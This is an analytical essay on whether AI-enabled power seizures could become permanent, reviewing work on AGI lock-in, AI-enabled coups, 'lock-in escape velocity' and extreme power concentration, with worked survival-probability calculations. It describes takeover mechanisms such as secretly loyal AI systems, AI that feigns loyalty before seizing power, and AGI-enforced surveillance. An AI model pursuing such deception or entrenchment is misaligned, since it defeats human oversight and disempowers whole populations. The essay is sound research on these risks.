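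People can reasonably reserve the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage that its holder can keep. An irreversible takeover would be far worse than a temporary one, so a word for that kind of advantage is useful. But fewer advantages qualify under this definition, and it changes what counts as evidence for one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leading state will become able to disarm all its rivals, and a 20% chance that a state in that position could stay dominant indefinitely. The chance of a DSA is then 30% in the weak sense and 6% in the strong sense. Someone who takes the 30% figure to refer to the strong sense overestimates the danger of permanent rule fivefold. Confusing the two senses leads to an overestimate whenever the chance of keeping power is below 100%.

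Most of the evidence in this debate concerns whether somebody could gain a decisive advantage. The Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can do in battle, and cheaper hardware and faster research are reasons to think that somebody might get such a lead. None of this shows that the winner could keep power for a century, so defenders of the strong definition need separate evidence for that.

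Being first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) is not enough for a decisive advantage, even in the weak sense. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that there is no discrete threshold for ASI, so the United States would not automatically become supreme by developing it a week before China. If Chinese AI always remained nearly as good as American AI, China would probably not lose its power. A country can lead for years without the gap ever being large enough to give it a decisive advantage.

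A formal model can also assume permanence through the payoffs it sets. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to AGI between two players. It assumes that the first AGI aligned with its leader brings "absolute domination" of the other player, so it sets the payoff for coming second at roughly zero. This is a strong assumption about how long domination lasts. If people value each year 5% less than the year before, and the loser receives nothing while dominated but then recovers completely, ten years of domination leaves the loser with about 60% of the value of an undisturbed future. Domination would have to last about sixty years to reduce this to 5%. If it were shorter, coming second would be bad but not worthless, and the players would have less incentive to take risks to win.

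Patell and Guest are careful writers, but they use the term in both senses. They define a DSA as something its holder can sustain indefinitely, which rules out a temporary one. Soon afterwards, they suggest that adversaries might believe an American DSA "would only be temporary", because those adversaries expect to catch up or to find advantages outside AI.

The possibility of losing a DSA also affects one of their mathematical results. In their model, State A is on course for a DSA. State B, which does not know whether State A is restrained or aggressive, must decide whether to start a war to prevent it. State A can make a promise that it would lose something by breaking. In the basic version, State B cannot learn State A's type from the promise, because an aggressive state would also make it, avoid the war, and decide later whether to break it.

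Patell and Guest then add a risk, *r*, that an aggressive state runs if it leaves its DSA unused, because State B might develop powerful AI and "erase the DSA". If *r* is at least as large as the losses from a war, and State A would lose enough by breaking the promise, an aggressive State A would prefer to fight at once. Only a restrained state would then make the promise, so State B could trust it. If State A could not lose its DSA, *r* would be zero and State B would again be unable to tell an aggressive state from a restrained one.

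Patell and Guest could defend their wording. The definition they borrowed refers to an ability to sustain a position, and a state that never uses an ability may lose it. State A could have kept its DSA by stopping State B's research, and lost it because it held back. This reading makes the paper consistent, but it also means that a DSA does not last by its nature, even in the strong sense. Whether it lasts depends on its holder repeatedly acting to stop rivals from catching up, and succeeding each time.

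## The view that lasting control is a separate achievement

If an advantage lasts only while its holder keeps acting to preserve it, staying in power has its own requirements, and several writers on AI have tried to identify them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the clearest reason for doing so. Concentrated power does not by itself permanently disempower everyone else, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation would fail.

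In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed account of how control could last. They claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values or goals far into the future. They also claim that people could build institutions out of AGI systems that would very probably pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would do this, and allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change.

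### Lock-in and lasting rule

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about the long run, after which far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. In what they call "global value lock-in", powerful actors who might have ended up adopting many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also use the term for value lock-in that ends sooner, as long as it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

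Under this definition, somebody could take over the world without locking anything in. A general might conquer every country, rule for thirty years and make no arrangement for the succession. The conquest would make it little easier to predict what the world will be like in a thousand years. Conversely, a world parliament might vote to have machines enforce a bill of rights indefinitely, which could lock in those rights without anyone seizing power.

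A locked-in feature can still change under the definition of lock-in that the philosopher William MacAskill calls the best he knows. His example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after someone builds aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is. A conquest could therefore have permanent effects even if the conquerors' regime did not survive.

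An earlier definition, by the philosopher Toby Ord, requires that key aspects of the future be "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because one would have to specify who is unable to make the change, which is difficult if the world contains beings designed not to want it. MacAskill adds that the people in power might be able to change their society but never do so. A dictator who could abolish his regime but certainly won't has locked it in under the uncertainty definition, but perhaps not under Ord's. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the uncertainty definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions in place from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

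### A constitution enforced by AGI

MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, condenses the argument for lasting control into a short procedure. He assumes that there is already a global hegemon and that it wants to lock in a constitution, which can be very complex. The hegemon then does four things:

1. It aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it.
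2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the systems doing the enforcing, which keep learning, still have their original goals.

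The first step requires solving the alignment problem, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Nobody has done this yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than a company in a competitive market. It would need only human-level AI. Because it could forbid rival systems, its own systems would not have to be fast or cheap, and it could spend a lot of time and money on understanding them. The AGI's values would also only need to be close to the founders'. One slightly imperfect handover to an AGI might suit the founders better than leaving their values to many generations of humans.

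Storing a mind would preserve much more than storing a text. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about a moral problem that a new technology has created. People could ask a stored AGI that had spent a long time discussing such cases with the founders.

For the second step, the institution would use aligned AGIs for every task it depends on, including energy production and administration. Its subjects could then no longer damage it by going on strike. They would have to do something actively harmful, which the institution could watch for. In the most extreme version, a separate AGI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together matched or exceeded the computing speed of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000,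 and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, more than six times what the world economy produces in a year.

That would have been impossible in 2022, so the argument relies on computation becoming cheaper. Its price has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the bill to $7 trillion and take about eight years at the fastest of these rates or twenty-six at the slowest. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up the fall and make the world much richer. They also think an institution could survive with far less surveillance if it kept others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from leaving to settle space beyond its control.

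The third step protects against accidents. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of the copies are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Similarly, several machines can perform each part of a calculation, with the most common result used in the next part. For a calculation with *w* operations, the corrected version needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is very large.

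This protection fails if the errors are not independent, as when a meteor destroys a whole computer. The institution would therefore keep its copies far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare, and asteroids and large volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mostly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years. An institution of machines could run on nuclear power until the air cleared.

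The fourth step deals with changes in an AGI's goals that error correction can't prevent. An AGI has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might change its goals even if every file remains intact. The original AGI, reloaded from storage, has learned nothing since its creation, so its goals have had no chance to drift. The institution can give it the relevant facts of a case and ask for a judgment. The institution can also give several copies the same facts in different orders, because a judgment that depends on the order is suspect.

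The method becomes less reliable over time. An AGI reloaded after ten thousand years might need to learn a great deal before it could understand the case, and that learning could change it too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the difference between drift and a sensible response to new facts depends on the goal in question. As a fallback, they suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that disturbed them, halt progress in philosophy, or even stop all technological and social change. But if it stopped technological change too early, it might never leave Earth, which will eventually become uninhabitable.

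The procedure also restricts the hegemon that carries it out. Suppose the constitution says that the founder rules for ten years and then holds elections. An AGI that faithfully enforced it would hold those elections even if the founder had changed his mind. The constitution could instead tell the AGI to obey him, but then the order could change whenever he changed his mind. MacAskill says he is more interested in whether values persist than in whether a particular individual or regime does. The argument therefore supports lasting goals more directly than lasting power for whoever seized it.

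MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference. Finnveden and colleagues give a reason for doubt. Human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one person might come into conflict as each pursued his own happiness, and each copy of Stalin would want to be in charge. They regard newly designed AGI as a better basis for a stable institution, which again suggests that a constitution is more likely to last than a dictator's rule.

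### The power the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues apply their argument to a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AGIs, and will try to survive and keep coercive power for as long as possible. They do not try to show that anyone will reach this position. In their summary, the institution reaches it because most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. A seizure of power might lead to the same position, but their argument would begin only after the seizure had succeeded.

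They therefore assume answers to the first two of the four questions, about gaining power and about reaching the whole world, and argue for an answer to the other two. The dominance they assume may be temporary at first. The institution does not have to be perfectly stable from the beginning, since it could invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to prepare for a few centuries. This idea is related to what MacAskill later named lock-in escape velocity.

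The argument depends a good deal on worldwide reach. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have fallen or changed: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion at home. Foreign intervention disappears only if no foreign powers remain. Advances in AI or medicine might end ageing, and a dominant institution might be able to keep new technologies and rebels from overpowering it if its AI enforcers stay loyal.

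They also give a general reason to expect stability eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. With a chance of one in a thousand each year, the probability is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. But this is no reason to expect that the first actor to dominate the world will be the one whose rule lasts. Several hegemons might rise and fall before some order lasted, and that order need not be a dictatorship.

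### What could still end such an institution

Permanence is a demanding standard. An institution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could achieve this, with some exceptions.

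The largest exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when they first met. The models they consider best suggest that humanity will probably not see one for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. The other cosmic limits, the end of usable resources and an event that disrupted the whole universe, matter as little here as they did for Bostrom's singleton.

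Several dangers could arise much sooner. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about military control. If power were centralised, a hack might cause worldwide problems, whereas a more decentralised world would suffer only local ones. Copies of an institution's software would not help much if they all shared the flaw the attacker had found. An institution might also rely on AI that is less capable but has more stable goals, and it would then have to stop everyone else from developing better systems. An institution might also stop because its own goals required it to.

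Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve the alignment problem, misaligned AI systems would be more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave humans in charge of an ordinary, changeable society. They do not discuss whether institutions could be stable after such a takeover.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by allowing no progress at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they give this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. They consider their arguments about preserving information and fending off threats solid, but they are less certain that AGIs would keep their goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

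The argument is therefore good evidence that lasting control may be possible for an institution that already dominates the world and has solved alignment. It provides no evidence about how likely a particular company or general who gains power is to meet those conditions.

### What may follow a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about a single person or small group using AI to take over a country. It treats the coup as complete when they seize power, before anyone has secured lasting control.

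They think AI that surpasses top human experts would make coups easier in several ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to him, which would pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped design, including some that eventually reached the military. A few people could also keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. In one scenario, a president restricts the most advanced hacking tools to himself and a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he disables some of the army's robots, takes control of the rest, and declares himself sole leader.

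Gaining power in this way may take very little force. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Their extreme cases include 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Nobody could have predicted from the number of soldiers which coup would last. French troops restored M'Ba within days, whereas Jerry Rawlings, who led the coup in Ghana, stayed in power until 2001.

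The report lists separately three things that might happen after an AI-enabled coup:

- The leader might replace all human supporters, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems, and then act entirely as he wished.
- If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might go on to control the rest of the world. They could do this by preventing other countries from developing powerful AI, building weapons that upset the balance of power, growing their economy faster than everyone else's, or taking control of solar energy in space.
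- The leaders might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals. Davidson and colleagues cite *AGI and Lock-in* for this.

The first item is about keeping power from insiders, the second about worldwide reach and the third about duration. Any of the three might not follow a successful coup. Davidson and colleagues also write that if the plotters' AI systems only pretend to share their aims, the coup might "temporarily succeed" until the systems take power for themselves.

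Popular descriptions again combine gaining power with keeping it. The introduction to AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast episode with Tom Davidson, asks whether a small group could "gain power over a large country, and lock in their power permanently". Most of the examples support the first half of that question, and a listener who says yes to it may not notice that they have also accepted the second.

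### Rule over a single state

In a footnote to the third item, Davidson and colleagues distinguish how long control lasts from how far it extends. They write that coup leaders with complete global dominance could lock in their control, but that outside powers could prevent this if the leaders held only one state.

A ruler of one state could still follow the whole AGI procedure at home. He could align an AGI with his constitution, arm it, store copies, and check its successors against the original. His subjects might then never be able to remove him, but none of this stops a foreign army from doing so. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also change a regime without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, and took them up again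 after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The footnote says that outsiders *could* prevent lock-in, but leaves open whether they would. Intervention might be too dangerous if the ruler had nuclear weapons. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks that one country could lock in its own order if it eventually became the global hegemon, or if it could permanently keep a share of world power. He suggests that a lasting balance of power might arise if defence became much easier than attack. Several dictatorships could then each be permanent without any ruling the others.

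Davidson and colleagues add in the same footnote that states might lock in treaties not to interfere with one another. MacAskill explains how two countries could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely. They would agree to align all their military and police AIs with it, and each would need to verify that the other had complied. Verification would require reading an AGI's goals from its weights, which he thinks future research might make possible in principle. A ruler would need such a treaty with every state strong enough to intervene.

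Worldwide reach is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting control. A treaty or strong defences might protect a smaller regime, and a global ruler could still fall to internal enemies or to his own machines. Worldwide reach does remove one of the most common reasons past regimes ended, which is defeat by a foreign power.

### Definitions of extreme power concentration

Some recent writers call the outcome they fear "extreme power concentration". Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. She distinguishes this from a power grab. Even the most powerful government today doesn't make all of those decisions, so she says there might be "a long path" between seizing one institution and deciding everything.

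Her definition also covers cases where nobody seizes power. In her fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government then merges all American AI development under a council. Apex's systems draft the council's proposals and filter the information its members receive. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could take control of the council by force, but they don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way. The scenario ends there, after six years, so it shows how power might become concentrated but not how long it would stay concentrated.

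A country might also gain worldwide power by growing faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. Suppose it starts with half of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 5%. It would need more than twenty years to reach 99%. During that time it would have to stop its technology from spreading, one of the conditions Hadshar lists. The country would therefore have to keep its lead for two decades before it dominated the world, which reverses the usual order.

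The 80,000 Hours profile discusses duration separately and makes a fairly modest claim, that extreme concentration of power would "probably be hard to reverse". Hadshar gives three reasons. If machines do all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force. A government run by AI could preserve a dead dictator's values. And a single global hegemon would face no external threats. The third reason follows almost directly from her definition of extreme concentration, which already includes worldwide reach. If a rival power were still making important decisions, power would not yet be extremely concentrated.

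Hadshar's definition of extreme power may also include duration. A group that ruled everywhere for ten years and then lost power had extreme power if "all of the important decisions" means only those made at the time, but not if it also includes the important decisions about the future that people will make in 2150. Her separate passage on reversal suggests that she means only decisions made at the time, since under the other reading it would be strange to add that the situation would *probably* be hard to reverse.

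*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, is more explicit. Its definition has three components: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

Stead and Hobbs place a decisive strategic advantage under the second component, as one means of military disempowerment, and describe it as sufficient to neutralise an adversary's defences and deterrent. They place a self-reinforcing lead in AI under the third component, because it might protect a leader from later challengers. In effect, they use "decisive strategic advantage" in its weak sense and require a separate reason to think the advantage will last.

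But the definition requires all three components. A world dictatorship that killed millions of people and collapsed after forty years would not count as extreme power concentration, because somebody reversed it. Stead and Hobbs define it this way to pick out the most extreme risks from the many harmful kinds of concentration that already exist. However, nobody could confirm at the time that a case met the definition, and the same is true of a singleton that needs permanent security. Elsewhere in the article they use a weaker standard, describing entrenched power as power that others cannot "easily" contest or override. A dictatorship that fell after forty years could have met that standard for most of its existence.

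Their definition also requires less reach than Hadshar's. A regime need only disempower a majority of people, so it could meet the reach condition by ruling five billion people while three billion live in independent states. Those states could do what Davidson and colleagues say outside powers could do, so such a regime might find the entrenchment condition especially hard to meet.

### Seizure, consolidation and entrenchment as phases

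Political scientists who study coups already distinguish taking power from keeping it. Zhu Qi, in *coups and autocoups*, devotes a chapter to power acquisition and leadership survival. It covers leaders installed by coups and leaders of autocoups, in which someone already in office illegitimately extends his power, and it treats consolidating power as a separate challenge. Even a complete theory of how leaders stay in office would not explain whether an order could last for a thousand years, because a leader's time in office ends at the latest when he dies.

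None of the works on AI discussed above names seizure, consolidation and entrenchment as successive phases. Stead and Hobbs come closest, but their components are conditions for an outcome to count as extreme, and they do not say that these must arise in order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a single verb for the whole process: countries or companies at the technological frontier could "convert" a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing on new sources of power. The wording distinguishes temporary advantage from permanent dominance, but new sources of power only make a holder stronger. To make its dominance permanent, the holder would also need protection from later challengers.

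Some of the cases fit poorly into a strict sequence of phases. Stead and Hobbs list replacing generals and senior officials with loyal AI as a way to entrench power, while Davidson and colleagues treat the same replacement as preparation for a coup. A president who did this while still obeying the law would become harder to remove before seizing any power. In Hadshar's scenario, the executives gradually cement their influence without ever seizing power at an identifiable moment. It is better to ask separately how control is gained, how far it reaches and how long it lasts, because the events relevant to one question may happen before, during or after those relevant to another.

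The table compares how the main works handle them.

| Work | Gaining power | Worldwide reach | Duration | Where they still merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden and colleagues | Assume it | Assume it | Argue for it separately and in detail | A "dominant institution" has both power and worldwide reach from the start |
| Forethought | Assumes it in the main case | Separates it, through single countries and treaties | Separates it | The Stalin example moves from lasting values to a lasting regime |
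| Davidson and colleagues | Treat it as the main subject | List it as a possible consequence | List it as a further consequence, dependent on reach or treaties | Loyal AI both carries out the coup and secures the ruler at home |
| 80,000 Hours | Separates a power grab from extreme concentration | Includes it in the definition | Discusses it separately as difficulty of reversal | "All of the important decisions about the future" may include later decisions |
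| Stead and Hobbs | Make it the first component | Require only a majority of people | Make entrenchment the third component | A seizure that somebody later reverses does not count as extreme |

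## The view that brief control can be extended until it is permanent

William MacAskill holds a position between the two views above. In a Forethought essay published in August 2025, he accepts that a new world government might have only a short grip on power, but argues that it could use each period in power to secure a longer one, until its control became permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

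### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

MacAskill's example is a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. During that time they make it very likely that they can stay for another twenty. In those twenty years they develop the means to stay for another forty, and so on. Three such periods total 70 years, and seven total 1,270.

The example doesn't specify what the leaders do in each period. They might stay in power for the first decade with ordinary police and good surveillance, spend that decade building an army of loyal robots, and only later have an AGI enforce their constitution. Their control could also become more complete over time. Forethought's October 2025 post *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* adds that a group might at first secure only its own position and fix particular laws or values later, without a grand plan.

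The name comes from "longevity escape velocity", the idea that people could live indefinitely once their life expectancy rises faster than they age. A sixty-year-old could live indefinitely even with no cure for ageing today, if each round of treatments kept her alive until better ones arrived.

In the same way, a government could pass the "point of no return" before anyone had the technology for permanent control. Suppose a world government takes office in 2040 with surveillance good enough to keep it in power for about ten years, and its engineers produce a reliably aligned AGI in 2047. Anyone who waited until 2047 to resist would face a government that already had the AGI. The last good opportunity to remove the government might have been in 2041, when its hold on power still looked temporary.

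But nobody in 2041 could be sure that this was the last opportunity. The engineers might fail, and a government that reached 2050 without the means to secure its next period could fall like any other. A point of no return in this sense is a date after which the later steps are likely to succeed, so identifying one requires forecasting all those steps.

MacAskill thinks lock-in escape velocity is probably already achievable, because AGI may be only years or decades away. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He thinks the founders of the United States may have achieved lock-in escape velocity. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced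 institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future.

The American founders are a better example of lasting values than of lasting power, since they held office for a few decades and then died. They also come to mind as an example because their constitution survived. France adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799, and an observer in 1800 would have had little basis for predicting which country's arrangements would still matter after AGI.

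### Whether a ruler would want to hold on

MacAskill says that a world dictator might later choose to give up power, or might reflect on his values at length and change them, so a global dictatorship would not necessarily lead to one specific future. But MacAskill expects people in power to try to keep it.

The most general reason a ruler would keep extending his control is that power is useful for almost any goal. A ruler who gives up control at the end of a period risks losing whatever he cares about to someone with other aims. A liberal would worry about a fascist successor and a fascist about a liberal one. If each time he considers stopping he prefers to continue a little longer, either could rule indefinitely without ever wanting to rule for a million years.

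AI could strengthen a ruler's motive to make his power permanent. If technology ended ageing, he could enjoy the benefits of power for much longer, so self-interest alone would be reason enough. An intelligence explosion would also give him respectable reasons to start entrenching his rule. For instance, widespread surveillance could help stop people from making bioweapons while also protecting the government that runs it.

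MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. His evidence for this is thin, since he cites a blog post at *Scientific American* and an online article on the psychopathology of dictators. His point about reflection is stronger. Moral views often improve because people have to defend them against objections, which a dictator never has to hear.

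History provides much more evidence that rulers try to make their control permanent than that they succeed for long. MacAskill lists purges by Pope Innocent III, Mary I, Elizabeth I, Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. Mary burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, but within a few years Elizabeth had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Pol Pot was still calling for purer cadres in 1978, and Vietnamese troops drove him out of the capital in January 1979. None of these rulers had AI, but their records show that rulers who want to keep power may be unable to, and MacAskill's argument requires both the desire and the ability in every period.

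A reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* on the EA Forum noticed that the leaders' motives stay constant in the story of the world government. This matters for the rest of the post, where MacAskill proposes using the same process for good. A leading country might pause frontier AI development for one month, find that it needed more time, and extend the pause repeatedly. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a one-year constitution, then renegotiate it when the year was up. He hopes this could lead to "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best outcome.

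In these cases the people involved are supposed to change their minds as they learn more, and the same could happen to a dictator. The reader also pointed out that with a series of ever longer conventions, people would lock in the world for a month, then a year, then longer, which is hard to distinguish from the process MacAskill fears.

### How fast the risk has to fall

MacAskill says the leaders would very likely get through each period, but he gives no number. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances for a world government.

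A government with a constant 5% chance of losing power each year has an even chance of surviving about 13.5 years. At 0.1% a year, that period is about 690 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the same 0.1%, taken from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, as the yearly risk of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that under any constant risk above zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

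MacAskill's government does better than this. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing in each period, however long the period is. Its chance of surviving the first seven periods is then 0.9^7, or about 48%. Even that requires the yearly risk to fall from about 1% in the first period, which lasts ten years, to about one in 6,000 in the seventh, which lasts 640 years. The government still fails eventually, because each new period cuts its chance of having survived by another tenth, and that chance tends to zero.

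Now suppose the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The table compares these cases with one in between, where the chance of failure falls more slowly.

| Chance of losing power | Survives 1,270 years (7 periods) | Survives about 10.5 million years (20 periods) | Survives without end |
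|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 28% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% in every period | 48% | 12% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the period) | 77% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on are the chances of failure in successive periods, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × (1 − *q*₃) × …

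Provided no single period brings certain failure, this is above zero only when *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + … adds up to a finite number. The halving chances add up to 20%. The chances in the third row keep shrinking, but their sum grows past any limit, so the government eventually falls. Even if the periods double and the risk in each one shrinks, the government can last forever only if the risk shrinks fast enough to keep the sum finite.

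MacAskill acknowledges this in a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay. He states the condition in terms of the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time for a society that has not yet left its current state. The society can stay in that state forever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite, which requires the rate to fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is time. A constant 10% risk per doubling period gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.15/*t*, which falls only as fast as 1/*t* and so doesn't meet the condition. The example in his main text may or may not meet it, depending on what "very likely" means in the later periods.

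*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that when the chance of survival declines as a sufficiently slow power of time, the expected lifespan is infinite. A government with such odds of survival is certain to fall eventually, but its expected time in power is infinite because the few histories in which it lasts are so long that they dominate the average. A claim that a regime would have an enormous expected lifespan can therefore be true even if the regime has no chance of lasting forever.

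This standard may be too high, because civilisation might end, and permanent power need not outlast it. Thirty-seven doubling periods cover more than a trillion years. A government with a 10% risk of losing power in each period has about a 2% chance of surviving them all, but with a 1% risk it has about a 69% chance. *What is existential security* similarly allows humanity's yearly risk of catastrophe either to trend downwards indefinitely or to stay extremely low and roughly stable. So MacAskill's government could rule for practically all of history without meeting the strict condition, though it would still have to make itself safer year by year over an immense span of time.

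### What would make the risk shrink

The total has to include every way of losing power, because a single risk that stays constant makes permanent rule impossible. If the government with an 81% chance of lasting forever also faces a separate 0.1% yearly risk that it cannot reduce, its chance of reaching 1,270 years drops to about 23%, and its chance of lasting forever drops to zero. A ruler therefore has to look for measures that keep reducing each risk.

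Backup copies protect well against accidents. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers something that survives as long as one copy remains, with destroyed copies replaced. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction each year, the yearly risks of losing every copy add up to a finite total as long as the owner adds one copy each time the system's age doubles. After a million years, the system would have about twenty copies. Permanence would require few copies if independent accidents were the only danger.

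Sandberg and Armstrong expect "common-mode" risks, which affect all copies identically, to dominate in practice, and beyond some point extra copies stop helping. For a government, one such risk is the shared software flaw that worries Finnveden and colleagues. Another is a rebellion that captures the whole system, which might depose the government and leave all of its files intact.

Spreading out makes disasters more independent but brings other risks. Eubanks observes that self-copying probes able to adapt to unexpected conditions could evolve and come back to compete with the system that launched them. Probes unable to change would not become competitors, but they might fail in conditions they were not designed for. Bostrom's error-correcting probes avoid the first danger but are more exposed to the second.

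A ruler who feared new weapons might instead ban research. That would prevent some threats but leave the existing ones in place. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe as depending on the level of technology. If technology stops at a level where the risk is positive, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Their subject is the survival of civilisation, but the same equation applies to a government. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could halt all change, but this would therefore make its rule permanent only if it had first reached a level of technology at which its risk of falling was close to zero.

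MacAskill's best reason for expecting the risk to shrink is that inventions may run out. If civilisation reaches "technological maturity", having discovered essentially everything it could, new technology can no longer upset the balance of power. He expects discovery to slow even before then, and better forecasting to help rulers avoid many mistakes.

The argument is mathematically sound, because a finite number of inventions can add only a finite amount of risk, but that total can still be large. If a thousand disruptive inventions remain and each has a 1% chance of bringing the government down, the government has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving them all. If each has a 0.01% chance, the government's chance of surviving is about 90%.

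Most of that danger might also come early. At the tenfold research speed that Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, a regime would face about a century's worth of new technology in its first ten years in power. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce weapons and ideologies that could overturn the existing order, so the first decade, which his example treats as the easy one, could be harder than any later one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being at a given level of technology from the risk of each new step. Passing through a level quickly reduces the first risk, but if every experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner does not change the total.

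In their model, risk can also fall before inventions run out. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they spend more on safety. Under some assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls far enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. A ruler might behave the same way, spending little on security while poor and a great deal once rich. But he would have less assurance of surviving than a planner facing accidents, because his rivals might be getting richer too.

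Ord discusses the "Lindy effect", the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how this can arise even though merely surviving does not make a government safer. If something has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, and there is no initial reason to favour one value for that chance over another, then after it has lasted *n* years the probability that it ends in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in 12 after ten years and one in 102 after a hundred.

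The estimated risk falls because observers have learned that the thing was probably robust all along, but it may be no less fragile than it was at the start. If a government had survived 10, 20 and 40 years in succession, it might be approaching lock-in escape velocity, or it might simply be the one that lasted, when several others could have taken power instead. The Lindy effect is also too weak to support MacAskill's example. Under Laplace's rule, a government that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting about ten more and about a 1% chance of reaching a thousand. Ord shows that the effect eventually fades if there is a minimum risk that no government can get below.

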